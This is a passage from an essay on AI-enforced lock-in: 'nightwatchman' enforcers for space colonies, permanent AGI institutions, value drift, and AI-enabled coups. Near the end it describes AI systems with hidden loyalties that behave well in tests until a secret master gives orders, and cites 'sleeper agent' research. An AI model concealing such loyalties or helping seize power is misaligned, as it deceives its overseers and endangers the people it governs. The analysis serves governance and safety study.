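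Even the three short rules settle a great deal, because a rule to respect property requires somebody to decide first who owns the galaxies. In the epilogue to the AI 2040 scenario, people receive claims to space resources and can sell them, so wealth from before AGI can turn into permanent ownership of the cosmos. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical forum post, objects that a person with one galaxy would die roughly a thousand times sooner than a person with a thousand, because lifespan would depend on how much energy a person had. The post compares the arrangement to Russia's voucher privatisation, in which ordinary people sold their shares in state companies cheaply and a few buyers gained control.

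According to *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, the supplement softens this somewhat by considering a waiting period before anyone can sell, and a staged release in which people receive 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The critic would go further and ban sales altogether, or leave everything beyond the first thousand light-years for later generations to allocate. A nightwatchman could enforce any of these schemes, so its code is only as fair as the distribution it protects. Whoever decides that distribution has enormous power before the first probe leaves.

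The rule against suffering is also difficult because nobody knows exactly what it forbids. According to the supplement, an advanced ASI might need to think hard to find the precise bounds of torture and slavery. One reader asked why people should not then have the ASIs settle the rest of moral philosophy before negotiating the rules. One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, but added that making AIs competent at philosophy may be very difficult.

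The code also permits many things that most people would hate. A dictator who stayed within the three rules could rule a colony indefinitely, and the rule about property might keep outsiders from removing him. One critic of AI 2040 fears that an autocracy with a guaranteed share of space could end up ruling as many as 10^52 future people. A fourth rule against tyranny would help those people, but the nightwatchman would then have to judge politics, and a short code is supposed to avoid that kind of discretion.

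A commenter on the proposal suggested using trials to find bad rules before anyone leaves. People's resources would grow tenfold at a time, with a pause after each step to see what had gone wrong. The commenter estimated that it would take about seven more steps for each person to reach a full share of the sun's output. The essay relies heavily on reflection, and trials seem a good complement to it because some failures are hard to foresee.

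Another drawback is surveillance. The nightwatchman has to detect attempts to build superweapons, launch spacecraft or disable its monitoring, and Forethought finds it plausible that it would have to watch every large industrial facility in each star system. Some people would regard any such future as less free and so less valuable. The essay proposes matching the scrutiny to the danger, since a few people evading galactic taxes would do little harm, but monitoring for vacuum decay has to be extremely robust. Bostrom's freedom tags would monitor individuals, which Forethought hopes will be unnecessary. That hope is justified only if the equipment needed to cause a catastrophe is always large, because watching factories would not be enough if a suitcase-sized device could cause one.

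Forethought's support is conditional. Without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code, it writes, "we would probably oppose it". It thinks nobody should trust a present-day government with this power, because the government could use surveillance meant for terrorists to find dissidents. But it expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

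### One design or many

If all the nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug could disable them all or turn each one against its colony. Forethought suggests that engineers could build them in very different ways to enforce the same code, but notes that each additional design makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. A flawed nightwatchman might let its star system destroy everything within reach.

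If each design independently has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using n designs instead of one raises the chance that at least one is flawed to 1 − 0.99^n, but lowers the chance that all of them are flawed to 0.01^n.

| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1 in 10^20 |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10^200 |

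If the designs police equal numbers of colonies, the average share of colonies with a flawed nightwatchman is 1% in every row. Adding designs leaves this average unchanged but replaces a small chance of losing everything with a large chance of losing a little. Forethought's own standard, a low expected number of failures, therefore gives no reason to prefer one number of designs over another.

The choice depends on how far the harm spreads. One failure is enough to allow vacuum decay, so that danger strongly favours a single design. *Destroying the universe* estimates a one-in-four chance that a galactic civilisation could trigger decay. On that estimate, a hundred designs leave about a 16% chance that decay is possible and some colonies are free to cause it, compared with 0.25% for a single design. Somebody would still have to trigger decay, but over a long enough future somebody probably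 would.

The risk of a flaw that turns nightwatchmen against their own colonists is a reason to use many designs. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all of them fall under a hostile machine, leaving no free colony to help. With a hundred designs, some colonies will probably fall, but nearly all will stay free, provided that a rogue nightwatchman cannot conquer its neighbours. This requires defence to be easier than attack, which Stone doubts.

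For astronomical suffering, the average number of colonies free to inflict it is the same with one design or many, so the arithmetic gives no clear answer. The choice depends on whether someone most wants to avoid a universe full of suffering, which favors many designs, or cannot accept even one such colony, which favors a single design. Illegal expansion is closer to vacuum decay, because one unpoliced colony can send probes into much of the empty space around it before meeting a defended border.

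A few designs provide most of the benefit. Going from one design to two makes total failure a hundred times less likely and only doubles the chance that at least one has a flaw. With a hundred designs, engineers would have to cut each design's chance of a flaw to about 0.01% to keep the chance of any flaw at 1%.

These figures assume that the designs would fail independently, which is optimistic. The same civilisation would build all the designs, probably with help from the same AIs, and every design would enforce the same code. If half of the 1% came from mistakes in the code, the chance of total failure could not fall below 0.5%, however many designs there were.

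The essay does not discuss another way to use several designs, which is to give each colony three different nightwatchmen that act by majority vote, with the same three in every colony. This system would fail only if at least two of the three were flawed, which has a probability of about 0.03%. It protects against both kinds of danger better than one design does. However, it would work only if any two of the machines could overpower the third, and it would not help against a mistake that all three shared.

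### Stone's alternatives

Forethought defends its proposal partly by comparing it with plans that would lock in more. One is a "hedonium shockwave", which would turn everything into pleasure and end all diversity. Another is a sovereign AI that makes every important decision in each star system. The nightwatchman looks moderate next to these, and the essay suggests that it may be close to the least lock-in that can prevent catastrophe. Testing that claim also requires comparing the nightwatchman with milder plans.

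Jordan Stone considers a wider range of remedies in a follow-up to his essay on interstellar travel. He argues that a galactic disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and divergent (acting independently, with values that can drift apart). Removing any one of these conditions reduces the danger. Stone does not favour any one remedy. He thinks that any plan drawn up now is extremely likely to be very bad, and that an ASI would replace it if people solved alignment.

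| Remedy | How much power it concentrates | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Nightwatchman in every colony | Total power inside each colony; across colonies, power for whoever can change the code | Flaws in a shared design or code; tyranny that breaks no rule |
| Cap on resources, with one strong enforcer | Very high | Disasters that need few resources; corruption of the enforcer |
| Cap on resources, enforced by peers | Low | Coalitions that reject the cap; anything faster than the neighbours' response |
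| Monitoring that only raises the alarm | Low | A colony whose own rulers are the offenders |
| Identical colonies | Very high at the start, for whoever writes the common programme | Mistakes in the programme |
| Not expanding | Moderate; somebody has to stop every launch | Disasters that begin at home; aliens |

The cap would allow each civilisation slightly less than the smallest amount of resources that could start a galactic disaster. Only the enforcer could lawfully hold more, so it could defeat anyone who exceeded the limit. Stone thinks the overall structure would work well in practice, but lists several difficulties. The enforcer must spread its forces widely enough to respond quickly, yet keep them concentrated enough to win. Several civilisations might also combine their resources, so the enforcer would have to oversee their communications and draw their borders, which he sees as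 in deep tension with free will. Its values might drift, and it might cause the disaster itself. Stone suggests that a council could oversee it, but a council without comparable force would have to rely on the enforcer's obedience.

A more basic weakness of the cap is that it works only if disasters require a lot of energy. Stone assumes that vacuum decay might, but triggering it through the Higgs field would require extreme precision and very little energy. Although the machinery might still be enormous, a limit on energy alone could miss the danger that most needs preventing.

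Civilisations could instead enforce the cap on one another, with several joining forces against any that exceeded it. Each has a reason to take part, because the cap also protects it from domination by a stronger neighbour. This would spread power far more widely than relying on a single enforcer. Stone objects that a few civilisations might decide the limit is foolish and pool their resources, which would probably happen often among billions of them. Forethought's point about distance is at least as damaging, because neighbours would learn of a violation late and each would hope another would deal with it. Peer enforcement might still restrain slow and visible expansion, much as alliances have sometimes restrained expanding states on Earth.

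Stone credits the idea of alarm-only monitoring to Jacob Watts. A machine intelligence spread throughout each civilisation's infrastructure would look for signs of something like vacuum decay and instantly delete everything irrelevant. It would have little power beyond alerting others. Stone finds this practical and expects it could expose a project long before anyone began building the equipment. It gives more protection for the power it requires than any other remedy, as long as the offenders are a small group inside a colony that wants to stop them. If the colony's government is the offender, the alarm has to go to another star, and help from there would take years to arrive and may be too weak to break through the colony's defences. The government could also remove the monitors, though their sudden silence would itself be a warning.

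One alternative is to keep colonies from diverging by having a computer run each star system with the same programme. All the colonies would then do roughly the same thing, and Stone puts the chance of a disaster in that case very close to either 0 or 1. Nightwatchmen that share a single design have the same problem. A central authority could send out corrections, but it would then be a single point of failure, and the colonists would have far less freedom than under a nightwatchman. Stone also considers whether advanced civilisations might converge on the same moral views without being forced to. They would need to agree only on not doing things that could destroy everyone. Such agreement would make the danger much smaller and remove the need for an enforcer, but people would have to rely on it before they could check whether it had happened.

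The last option is to stay in one star system. A single system with a one-in-a-billion risk per century would run a total risk of about 0.1% over a million centuries, so this option reduces the cumulative danger more than any of the others. But Stone says it is not a serious option, because it gives up nearly all the resources of the reachable universe. He prefers variants that keep some of the benefit, such as sending out machines that harvest energy but house no independent actors, or letting people flourish in virtual worlds from which they cannot affect anything outside.

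Staying at home also needs enforcement, because a ban on leaving fails if even one group launches a probe that can copy itself. Somebody has to watch every launch site in the solar system for as long as the ban lasts. That is a much smaller task than policing a galaxy, and human officials might manage it, since messages cross the inner solar system in minutes. But if aliens exist, staying at home leaves the galaxy's safety to them. The nightwatchmen would have trouble with aliens too, because they have a decisive advantage only over colonies that grew up under their control.

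## How automated enforcement could last indefinitely

The nightwatchmen would have to enforce their code for millions of years, and a ban on leaving the solar system would have to hold for as long as anybody wanted to leave. Oppressive regimes have lasted nowhere near that long. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and the Nazis ruled Germany for 12. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the rule of North Korea's Kim dynasty at 76 years and counting. Whether machines could last longer depends on why regimes fall and whether the same causes would bring down an institution that needs no human staff.

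### What has ended past regimes

*AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology and values, and internal rebellion as causes of institutional change. These causes overlap, and the paper does not present the list as complete. Foreign intervention is the most obvious. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. For example, Japan almost entirely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

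The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god except Aten, the sun disc, and gave his monuments names meaning that they would stand for ever. His project failed because he died. Egyptians gradually went back to their old gods and pulled down many of the monuments. New technology can change what people believe even while a ruler is alive, as printing did in the Reformation. Every ruler so far has also needed soldiers, officials and workers, and so has faced the threat of rebellion.

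In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan concentrates on succession and foreign rivals. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume fairly normal lives after Mao. To last, a totalitarian regime therefore has to find new leaders as committed as the old ones. But while freer countries exist, it can't keep its future leaders ignorant of life elsewhere without falling dangerously behind, and what they learn is demoralising. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in other societies were obviously "richer and happier".

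Caplan concludes from this dilemma, which he previewed on Econlib (2005), that the great technological danger is anything that helps to solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. He gives a genetic example in a passage reprinted in Bet On It's *Genetic Engineering Is Reproductive Freedom*, where a regime bars people with genes for critical thinking from the party, or breeds loyal citizens in test tubes, until a secret sceptic has almost no chance of reaching the top. A world government would remove the foreign half of the dilemma because, like Bostrom's bad singleton, it would have no freer neighbours.

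An AI that kept a ruler's goals after the ruler died would solve the succession problem more directly than breeding would.

### The claim and its conditions

The central claim of *AGI and Lock-in* has three parts, all of which assume that AGI exists:

1. People could preserve very detailed statements of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AGI-based institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently and faithfully, until something external stopped them or the values themselves required them to stop.
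3. Such an institution could keep working towards its goals for millions of years at least, and possibly for trillions, provided that a large majority of the economic and military powers in the world agreed to found it and gave it the means to defend itself against external threats.

The paper assumes that the powers agree, so it does not show that anyone could found the institution against serious opposition. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman claim only that the institution is feasible, not that anybody is likely to build it, and they allow that almost nobody may want to create something whose goal they could not later change. They think it could be an existential catastrophe if it preserved bad values, but could also be useful for protecting basic human rights. Their argument requires only AI of roughly human ability, not ASI.

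### Storage, copies and force

Errors in storage turn out to be the easiest source of change to remove. The basic method is to store each bit of data several times and go by the majority. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, the economist Philip Trammell asked how much redundancy would keep a petabyte of data, about 8 × 10^15 bits, free of errors for a billion years with 99% confidence. Finnveden assumed that a given bit of ordinary computer memory flips with probability p = 1.5 × 10^−11 per day. The computer keeps N copies of each bit, and once a day resets them all to the majority value. It loses the bit only if k = (N + 1)/2 copies flip on the same day. Over T days, the chance of that is roughly

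C(N, k) · p^k · T

where C(N, k) is the number of ways of choosing k copies out of N. The approximation holds when the result is small. A billion years is 3.65 × 10^11 days, which gives:

| Copies of each bit | Chance of losing a given bit | Expected errors in the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | Nearly every bit is unreliable |
| 3 | About 1 in 4 billion | About 2 million |
| 5 | About 1 in 10^20 | About 0.0001 |

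Finnveden would also keep the data at five sites, for a total of 25 copies, in case an earthquake or a careless technician destroys one site. Trammell wondered whether the overhead would weaken a civilisation that had competitors. It might if everything needed 25 copies, but the institution could store only a few crucial files this way. The calculation assumes that memory errors are independent and that a working civilisation keeps replacing the hardware. Both assumptions seem reasonable for stray bit flips, but a sabotaged update could corrupt every copy at once.

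Even a perfectly preserved text needs someone to apply it, so the paper suggests storing a mind that knows what the founders wanted, either an AGI or a digital emulation of a human brain. The institution starts a fresh copy to consult on each hard case. The AIs that do the daily work have to learn, which may change them, but the institution can keep resetting them to a tested state. Less experienced copies can also supervise those that have learned a great deal. This removes both ageing and Caplan's succession problem, because the successor is the same mind as the founder.

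The institution would rely on a monopoly of force to defend itself against rebellion and invasion. Loyal AIs would run the army, the power stations and the administration, so a general strike could not bring it down. Anyone who wanted to harm it would have to take active steps, which it could watch for. In the extreme case, it could assign one AGI to each person. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. That is about $88,000 a year for each person watched, roughly seven times world output per head. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. Even at the slowest rate, the cost per person would fall to about $400 a year after three decades. According to the paper, much less surveillance would probably be enough.

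New technology is harder to deal with, but an institution could ban research that threatened it, including research into better AI than its own, or stop technological progress altogether. Complete stagnation would eventually be fatal, because the sun will end all complex life on Earth in one or two billion years, but the institution could still last for millions of years. Natural disasters would threaten an automated institution less than they threaten people. An asteroid or a supervolcano does most of its worldwide damage by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the sky cleared.

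### An AGI that enforces a constitution

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that one country, company or alliance dominates the world after the arrival of AGI and wants to fix a constitution for ever. It would first align an AGI to understand the constitution and have the goal of enforcing it, then give the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country, or the builders might design every military and police machine to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. The hegemon would store copies of the AGI in several places and occasionally reload the original to check that later AGIs had kept their goals as they learned. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask them what the US Constitution means.

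The machines would also look for and stop any attempt to build armed machines with other loyalties, which would make the constitution a permanent enforcement system. A court can rule that a government has broken the law, but it depends on others to act on the ruling. Here, the constitution's interpreter would either command the army or be the only interpreter the army accepts.

MacAskill does not think the scheme needs a world hegemon. A single country could adopt it at home, and its constitution would last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that all the military and police AIs on both sides were aligned with the treaty. To do this, they would need to read an AI's goals from the numbers that make up its network. MacAskill expects both sides would want some such treaties to avoid the losses of war,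 though the treaties need not be permanent.

MacAskill also describes how a temporary arrangement could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can be fairly sure of keeping power for ten years. They use those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". How well it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk stays at 10% in every stage, the leaders have about a 17% chance of lasting the 17 stages needed to pass a million years. If it starts at 10% and halves with each stage, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power.

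Other technologies could make enforcement easier or even unnecessary. If Stalin had been able to copy his own mind, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with himself. A future dictator might design citizens who sincerely approve of the regime and so don't need to be watched. MacAskill also suggests that moral progress may depend on new generations growing up without their elders' convictions. If so, a society that designed its children could stop improving morally even without a dictator.

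He thinks events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to fix important features of the long-run future, though he is not confident of this. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1%, based on what it calls a highly simplified calculation. The two judgements are compatible because a lasting liberal constitution would also fix important features of the future without being totalitarian.

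### Could its values drift?

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about alignment and drift than about the rest of their case. They say the arguments about storage and defence against disruption seem "solid". They know of no credible objection to perfectly stable AI values, but they cannot show that they have found and excluded every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

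Error correction ensures that a computer runs an AGI's program correctly, but the AGI's goals can still change as the program runs. An AGI whose goals were stored in a separate file could learn freely without altering them. Jim Buhler, another commenter, remarked that lock-in would then be the default and would need no special institution. Finnveden agreed that most of the paper's precautions against drift would then be unnecessary. Those precautions are mainly meant for the harder case, in which an AGI's values resemble human ones and are spread over many habits of thought, so that a new experience might shift them.

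The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality makes values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that firms, cities and nations can live indefinitely yet often change their values greatly, and that software, which is also immortal, "consistently rots". Neither comparison is decisive. Cities change largely because their people die and disagree, and old software usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed. Unlike a city, the proposed institution would keep an unchanged original for comparison. But the software comparison is still a fair warning, because an enforcer's surroundings will change too.

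Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on decision theory, raised a more difficult problem in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. In his example, a civilisation has locked in the goal of producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds an argument for a new kind of hedonium (matter arranged to produce pleasure) that is supposedly twice as efficient as the old. The argument seems convincing because of a flaw in how all the civilisation's AIs reason, and the new material produces something other than pleasure, even though the stored values remain intact. Resets and majority votes would not help, since a fresh copy with the same flaw would find the same argument convincing.

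The paper's last resort is to forbid any reasoning that might cause drift, even if that halts philosophy. Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter to catch all such reasoning. Finnveden answered that a civilisation could be "unreasonably conservative", with most AIs doing narrow jobs, a few advancing engineering, and none doing anything resembling ethics, though he added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai replied that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely, so a civilisation could hardly halt philosophy while still developing technology. He also thought that the value lost through lock-in mattered more than whether lock-in was feasible, since a method that threw away 99% of the universe's potential value would still count as feasible.

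Dai's objection applies most strongly to a civilisation that tries to lock in a whole moral theory, and less to one that only bans a few weapons. The paper points out that a system built to prevent the use of weapons of mass destruction need not decide every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all the flagrant ones and rarely interferes with ordinary life. The nightwatchman's code falls somewhere between a whole moral theory and a weapons ban. Enforcing its ban on destroying the universe mostly requires knowledge of physics, but enforcing its ban on astronomical suffering requires a view about which beings can suffer, and a clever but bad argument could change that view.

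Another commenter, Michael Plant, asked how worries about lock-in fit with the common fear that nobody will be able to align AI. Finnveden replied that alignment might be possible but still fail because people run out of time. A dominant institution would also have an easier task than today's developers. It could ban competing AIs, which would let it use slow, expensive ones and examine them for as long as it liked. If alignment fails altogether, misaligned AIs would probably end up ruling the world, according to the paper, and that would be unlikely to restore the cycle of rising and falling regimes.

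### Could it misread an old text?

A reloaded copy of the original AI has not drifted, but it knows nothing about what has happened since its creation. It must be briefed before it can judge a case, and whoever briefs it can influence the verdict. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests waking many copies, giving them the evidence and arguments in different orders, and letting them discuss how to brief one another. If the verdict depends on the order, the institution knows that something has gone wrong. This would make the process less arbitrary, but according to the paper it probably could not remove all arbitrariness.

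The copies would sometimes disagree. Madison and Hamilton defended the Constitution together in *The Federalist*, but by 1791, only a few years after it was written, they disagreed over whether it allowed Congress to create a national bank. Copies of them would presumably still disagree. The paper suggests that the institution then choose an option that may be poor but is definitely not catastrophic. For an enforcer guarding against the end of the world, that will usually mean forbidding whatever it is unsure about. As the world moved further from anything the founders had imagined, the list of forbidden acts would probably grow, even though nobody had changed the code.

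### Could outsiders overpower it?

Once an institution dominates the Earth, the main outsiders left are aliens, who might be stronger. *AGI and Lock-in* cites models in which humanity first sees another civilisation after billions of years. Hanson expects competition from aliens in roughly a billion years and concludes that "forever" is the wrong word. This is a fair objection to the claim that an institution could last trillions of years, but it matters little for concerns about the next million.

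Computer security is a more immediate problem, and it is the paper's main uncertainty about threats from within the institution's territory. Where power is centralised, a single hack might do worldwide damage, while in a more divided world the same hack would have been a minor local problem. Redundant copies would not prevent this, just as backups would not protect the nightwatchmen from a design mistake they all share.

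The institution might also never become dominant. In a reply on the forum page for *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden agreed that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. But he still saw a real chance that one institution would dominate, that the powers would agree on a stable compromise, or that strong defences would make each of them permanent. Hanson is more sceptical of a takeover, because he doubts that any one AI will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his essay, wondered whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight and evolve as living things do. If attack is easier than defence, they probably would, and those best at fighting would survive.

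Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they say their arguments give fairly robust support for a probability of at least 20% that this is possible. Those figures seem reasonable for a civilisation willing to stagnate, but they are less reassuring for the nightwatchmen, which would have to enforce a fixed code among colonists who were free to invent, argue and change.

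### What permanence changes

A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year lasts 50 years on average. Many of its subjects can hope to outlive it, and a bad law does harm for two or three generations. If the regime instead lasted a million years, the law would do harm for 20,000 times as long. When argument and revolt have failed to correct a political mistake, people have still been able to wait for the regime to fall, and a permanent regime would remove that last remedy. 80,000 Hours says stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction, or worse, because it would end any hope that things might improve.

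*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a permanent institution might resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. It notes that a government able to prevent revolutions could still allow elections. This is probably the best form permanence could take. But the machine would have to decide who may vote and whether a vote was fair, and nobody could overrule it if it got either wrong.

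MacAskill would like humanity to reflect for a long time before making any irreversible choice, though he accepts that it may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies on Overcoming Bias that any central power strong enough to hold back competition during the reflection could become the permanent ruler. An enforcement system meant to be provisional would face the same difficulty, because its builders would have to make it strong enough to hold its position before they had decided whether it should keep that position.

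Permanent enforcement could also make losses permanent. A party that loses an election can campaign again, and a state that accepts a bad treaty can hope to renegotiate it when it is stronger. But if the winner's rules are upheld by an enforcer that will never weaken, neither the losers nor their descendants will get another chance to change them. A state that could accept a rival's victory for a generation might therefore refuse the same terms, or even fight, if it expected them to last for ever.

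## Why a system that can police everyone can also be used to rule them

The fear that protectors will become rulers is much older than AI. In *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, the political scientist Barry Weingast describes an economic version of the problem. Markets need a state that protects property and enforces contracts, but a state strong enough to do this can also confiscate everyone's property. Weingast's answer is limited government, in which institutions credibly commit the state to respecting economic and political rights. He attributes much of its rise in England and the United States to federalism, which divides authority between central and local governments.

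A promise not to confiscate property would offer little protection by itself, because a state that can take property can usually break its promises too. Federalism helps because local governments keep some power of their own, which the central government has to take into account. But if a system can overpower everyone acting together, its commander doesn't have to take anyone else's power into account.

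### Why armies usually stay loyal

Rulers have the same problem with their armies. An army strong enough to defeat the state's enemies can also depose the ruler, but a weaker one may lose the war. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite an estimate that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But they think the usual statement of the dilemma overlooks the fact that a general who overthrows the ruler still has to fight the enemy.

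In their model, a ruler gives a general an army. Call its effective strength s, the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have strength 1 and the outside enemy has strength T. The chance of winning a fight is one's own strength divided by the combined strength of both sides, so the general beats the guards with probability s/(s + 1) and the enemy with probability s/(s + T). If he stays loyal and defeats the enemy, he receives b, his share of the existing order. If he seizes power and then defeats the enemy, he receives 1, the full value of ruling. Attempting a coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. A coup is therefore worth attempting when

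s/(s + T) × [s/(s + 1) − b] > c

If the army has strength 4, a loyal general's share is 0.5 and the coup cost is 0.1, then the left side is 0.15 against an enemy of strength 4, and the general rebels. Against an enemy of strength 8, it falls to 0.1 and he stays loyal, because he would probably not survive as ruler. A ruler who knows how serious the threat is can always prevent a coup, although sometimes only by leaving the army too weak for the war. Coups happen in the model when the general knows more about the enemy than the ruler does. The ruler may arm the general against a large threat that turns out to be small, which leaves the general with little reason to stay loyal.

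This result is reassuring about ordinary armies, but much less so about a finished enforcement system. As s grows far beyond the ruler's guards and every outside threat, both fractions approach 1, and seizing power is worthwhile whenever b + c is less than 1. McMahon and Slantchev assume that it is for every general. The system exists to remove the danger that might have kept its commander loyal. The gap in knowledge would probably also be wider than in an ordinary army. The details of how to destroy a civilisation have to stay secret, so the people running the system would know far more about the threat than the people deciding how much power it needs.

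The inequality would not apply to a machine with no wish to rule, since ruling would be worth nothing to it. But the people who give the machine its orders would still have ordinary human ambitions.

### Guards who watch one another

*But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture of the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007), explains how people enforce many rules tolerably well even though every guard seems to need another guard, in a chain that never ends. Some enforcement needs no guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of cars that leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials are honest and powerful enough to discipline the rest. Voters can remove the officials who supervise the police, while the police protect the voters. Three guards can also watch one another in a circle, while one of them also watches the treasure.

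Hurwicz says the circle works only if being watched makes each guard honest. Three guards who prefer to share the treasure can watch each other perfectly and still steal it. Hurwicz also distinguishes the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which includes illegal moves, and he counts enforcement as successful when illegal moves are less attractive than legal ones. In the arrangement with voters, every president has the illegal move of staying in office after losing an election. What usually makes it unattractive comes from outside the arrangement, because soldiers, police and civil servants might stop obeying.

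The tyre spikes resemble autonomous enforcement most closely, because they work without anybody's consent. They are safe because they can do only one thing, so a mayor can't send them to arrest a rival. A mayor who controlled a machine that can find and overpower anyone could do this by giving it a new target.

A human guard might also be unable to tell what such a machine was doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that governors and governed have comparable minds. He proposes six tests for an authority far more capable than its subjects: legitimacy, accountability, corrigibility (whether people can correct it), non-domination, subsidiarity (whether it leaves decisions at the lowest suitable level) and institutional resilience. A gap in ability most directly weakens accountability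 and corrigibility, because an inspector who can't follow the machine's reasoning has to take its explanations on trust. Another machine could do the inspecting, but that again raises Juvenal's question of who would guard the guard.

### What automation takes away

Soldiers can bring down a ruler without mounting a coup. Jack Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can also be disloyal by failing to put down a popular uprising. This takes much less courage and planning than a coup, since soldiers may only have to stay in barracks. Rulers who depend on commanders also have to share power with them. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels last partly because of such power-sharing, which is credible because the leader and the commanders fought together. A ruler with an obedient automated army doesn't have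 to share power with commanders, and the whole army will act against an uprising when ordered to.

Autonomous enforcement might do some good. Generals have often overthrown elected governments, and a machine that obeyed the law could not be used to help them. But the machine might obey a person instead. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state: AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful AI.

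An enforcement system could become openly loyal to one leader without anyone plotting it. In one scenario described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, a government buys military robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. The robots then carry out some illegal orders. An enforcement system would face the same ambiguity whenever two authorities disagreed about what was legal, and a president could describe the opposition's next move as an attack on the system. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. If one per cent of an enforcement system could defeat a national army, it would be unsafe for any one person to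 command even that much of it.

An AI with a hidden loyalty would behave well in tests and at work until the person it secretly served gave it an order. In one imagined scenario, a chief executive replaces the staff of an AI company with obedient AI systems, then orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal. Each generation passes the loyalty to its successor, until one of them designs weapons for the state. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their real goal until they can act on it. Hidden loyalty is especially valuable to a plotter when the enforcement system is permanent, because it needs to be inserted only once. Thirty years of good conduct would be weak evidence against it, since a secretly disloyal system would behave just as well while it waited for orders.

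Auditors could look for hidden loyalties directly. The paper recommends giving them access to the model's internal workings, its training data, the training code and the full history of changes to that code. But a company far ahead of everyone else might be the only organisation able to understand its own system.

If only a few people had access to artificial superintelligence (ASI), they could use its superhuman ability in weapons design, hacking and political strategy while everyone else had much weaker tools. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) states that, under present conditions, perhaps one to ten individuals would control the first ASI. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that companies could use such systems internally without outsiders detecting how much power they were gaining.

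Forethought recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with many independent parties so that each can check the others. An enforcement system conflicts with this usual remedy because it has to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, including the ability to build a rival system. Good design might help with the other two routes, but exclusive access is part of an enforcement system's design.

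Checks inside the project could still help a good deal while people are building the system. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that the US Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over key decisions. Separate teams would audit the project and measure its risks, and employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, under a procedure that would have to resolve complaints as well as record them. However, these measures rely on employees who notice wrongdoing, and the completed system may have very few employees. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards it recommends, but argues that removing them would have significant downsides for the leader, and that many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

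### Surveillance and unrest in China

Governments already use AI to watch people, though human police still act on most of what it finds. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined records of almost three million Chinese government purchases with news reports of more than 9,000 episodes of unrest. It found that local authorities bought more facial recognition technology in the quarter after unrest in their area.

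The economists used the weather to test whether police purchases of facial recognition reduced unrest. People protest more on fine days, and the weather does not depend on what the police have bought. Fine weather increased unrest less in places that had already bought more facial recognition. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software for both government and private customers, so spending on repression also helped to pay for new technology.

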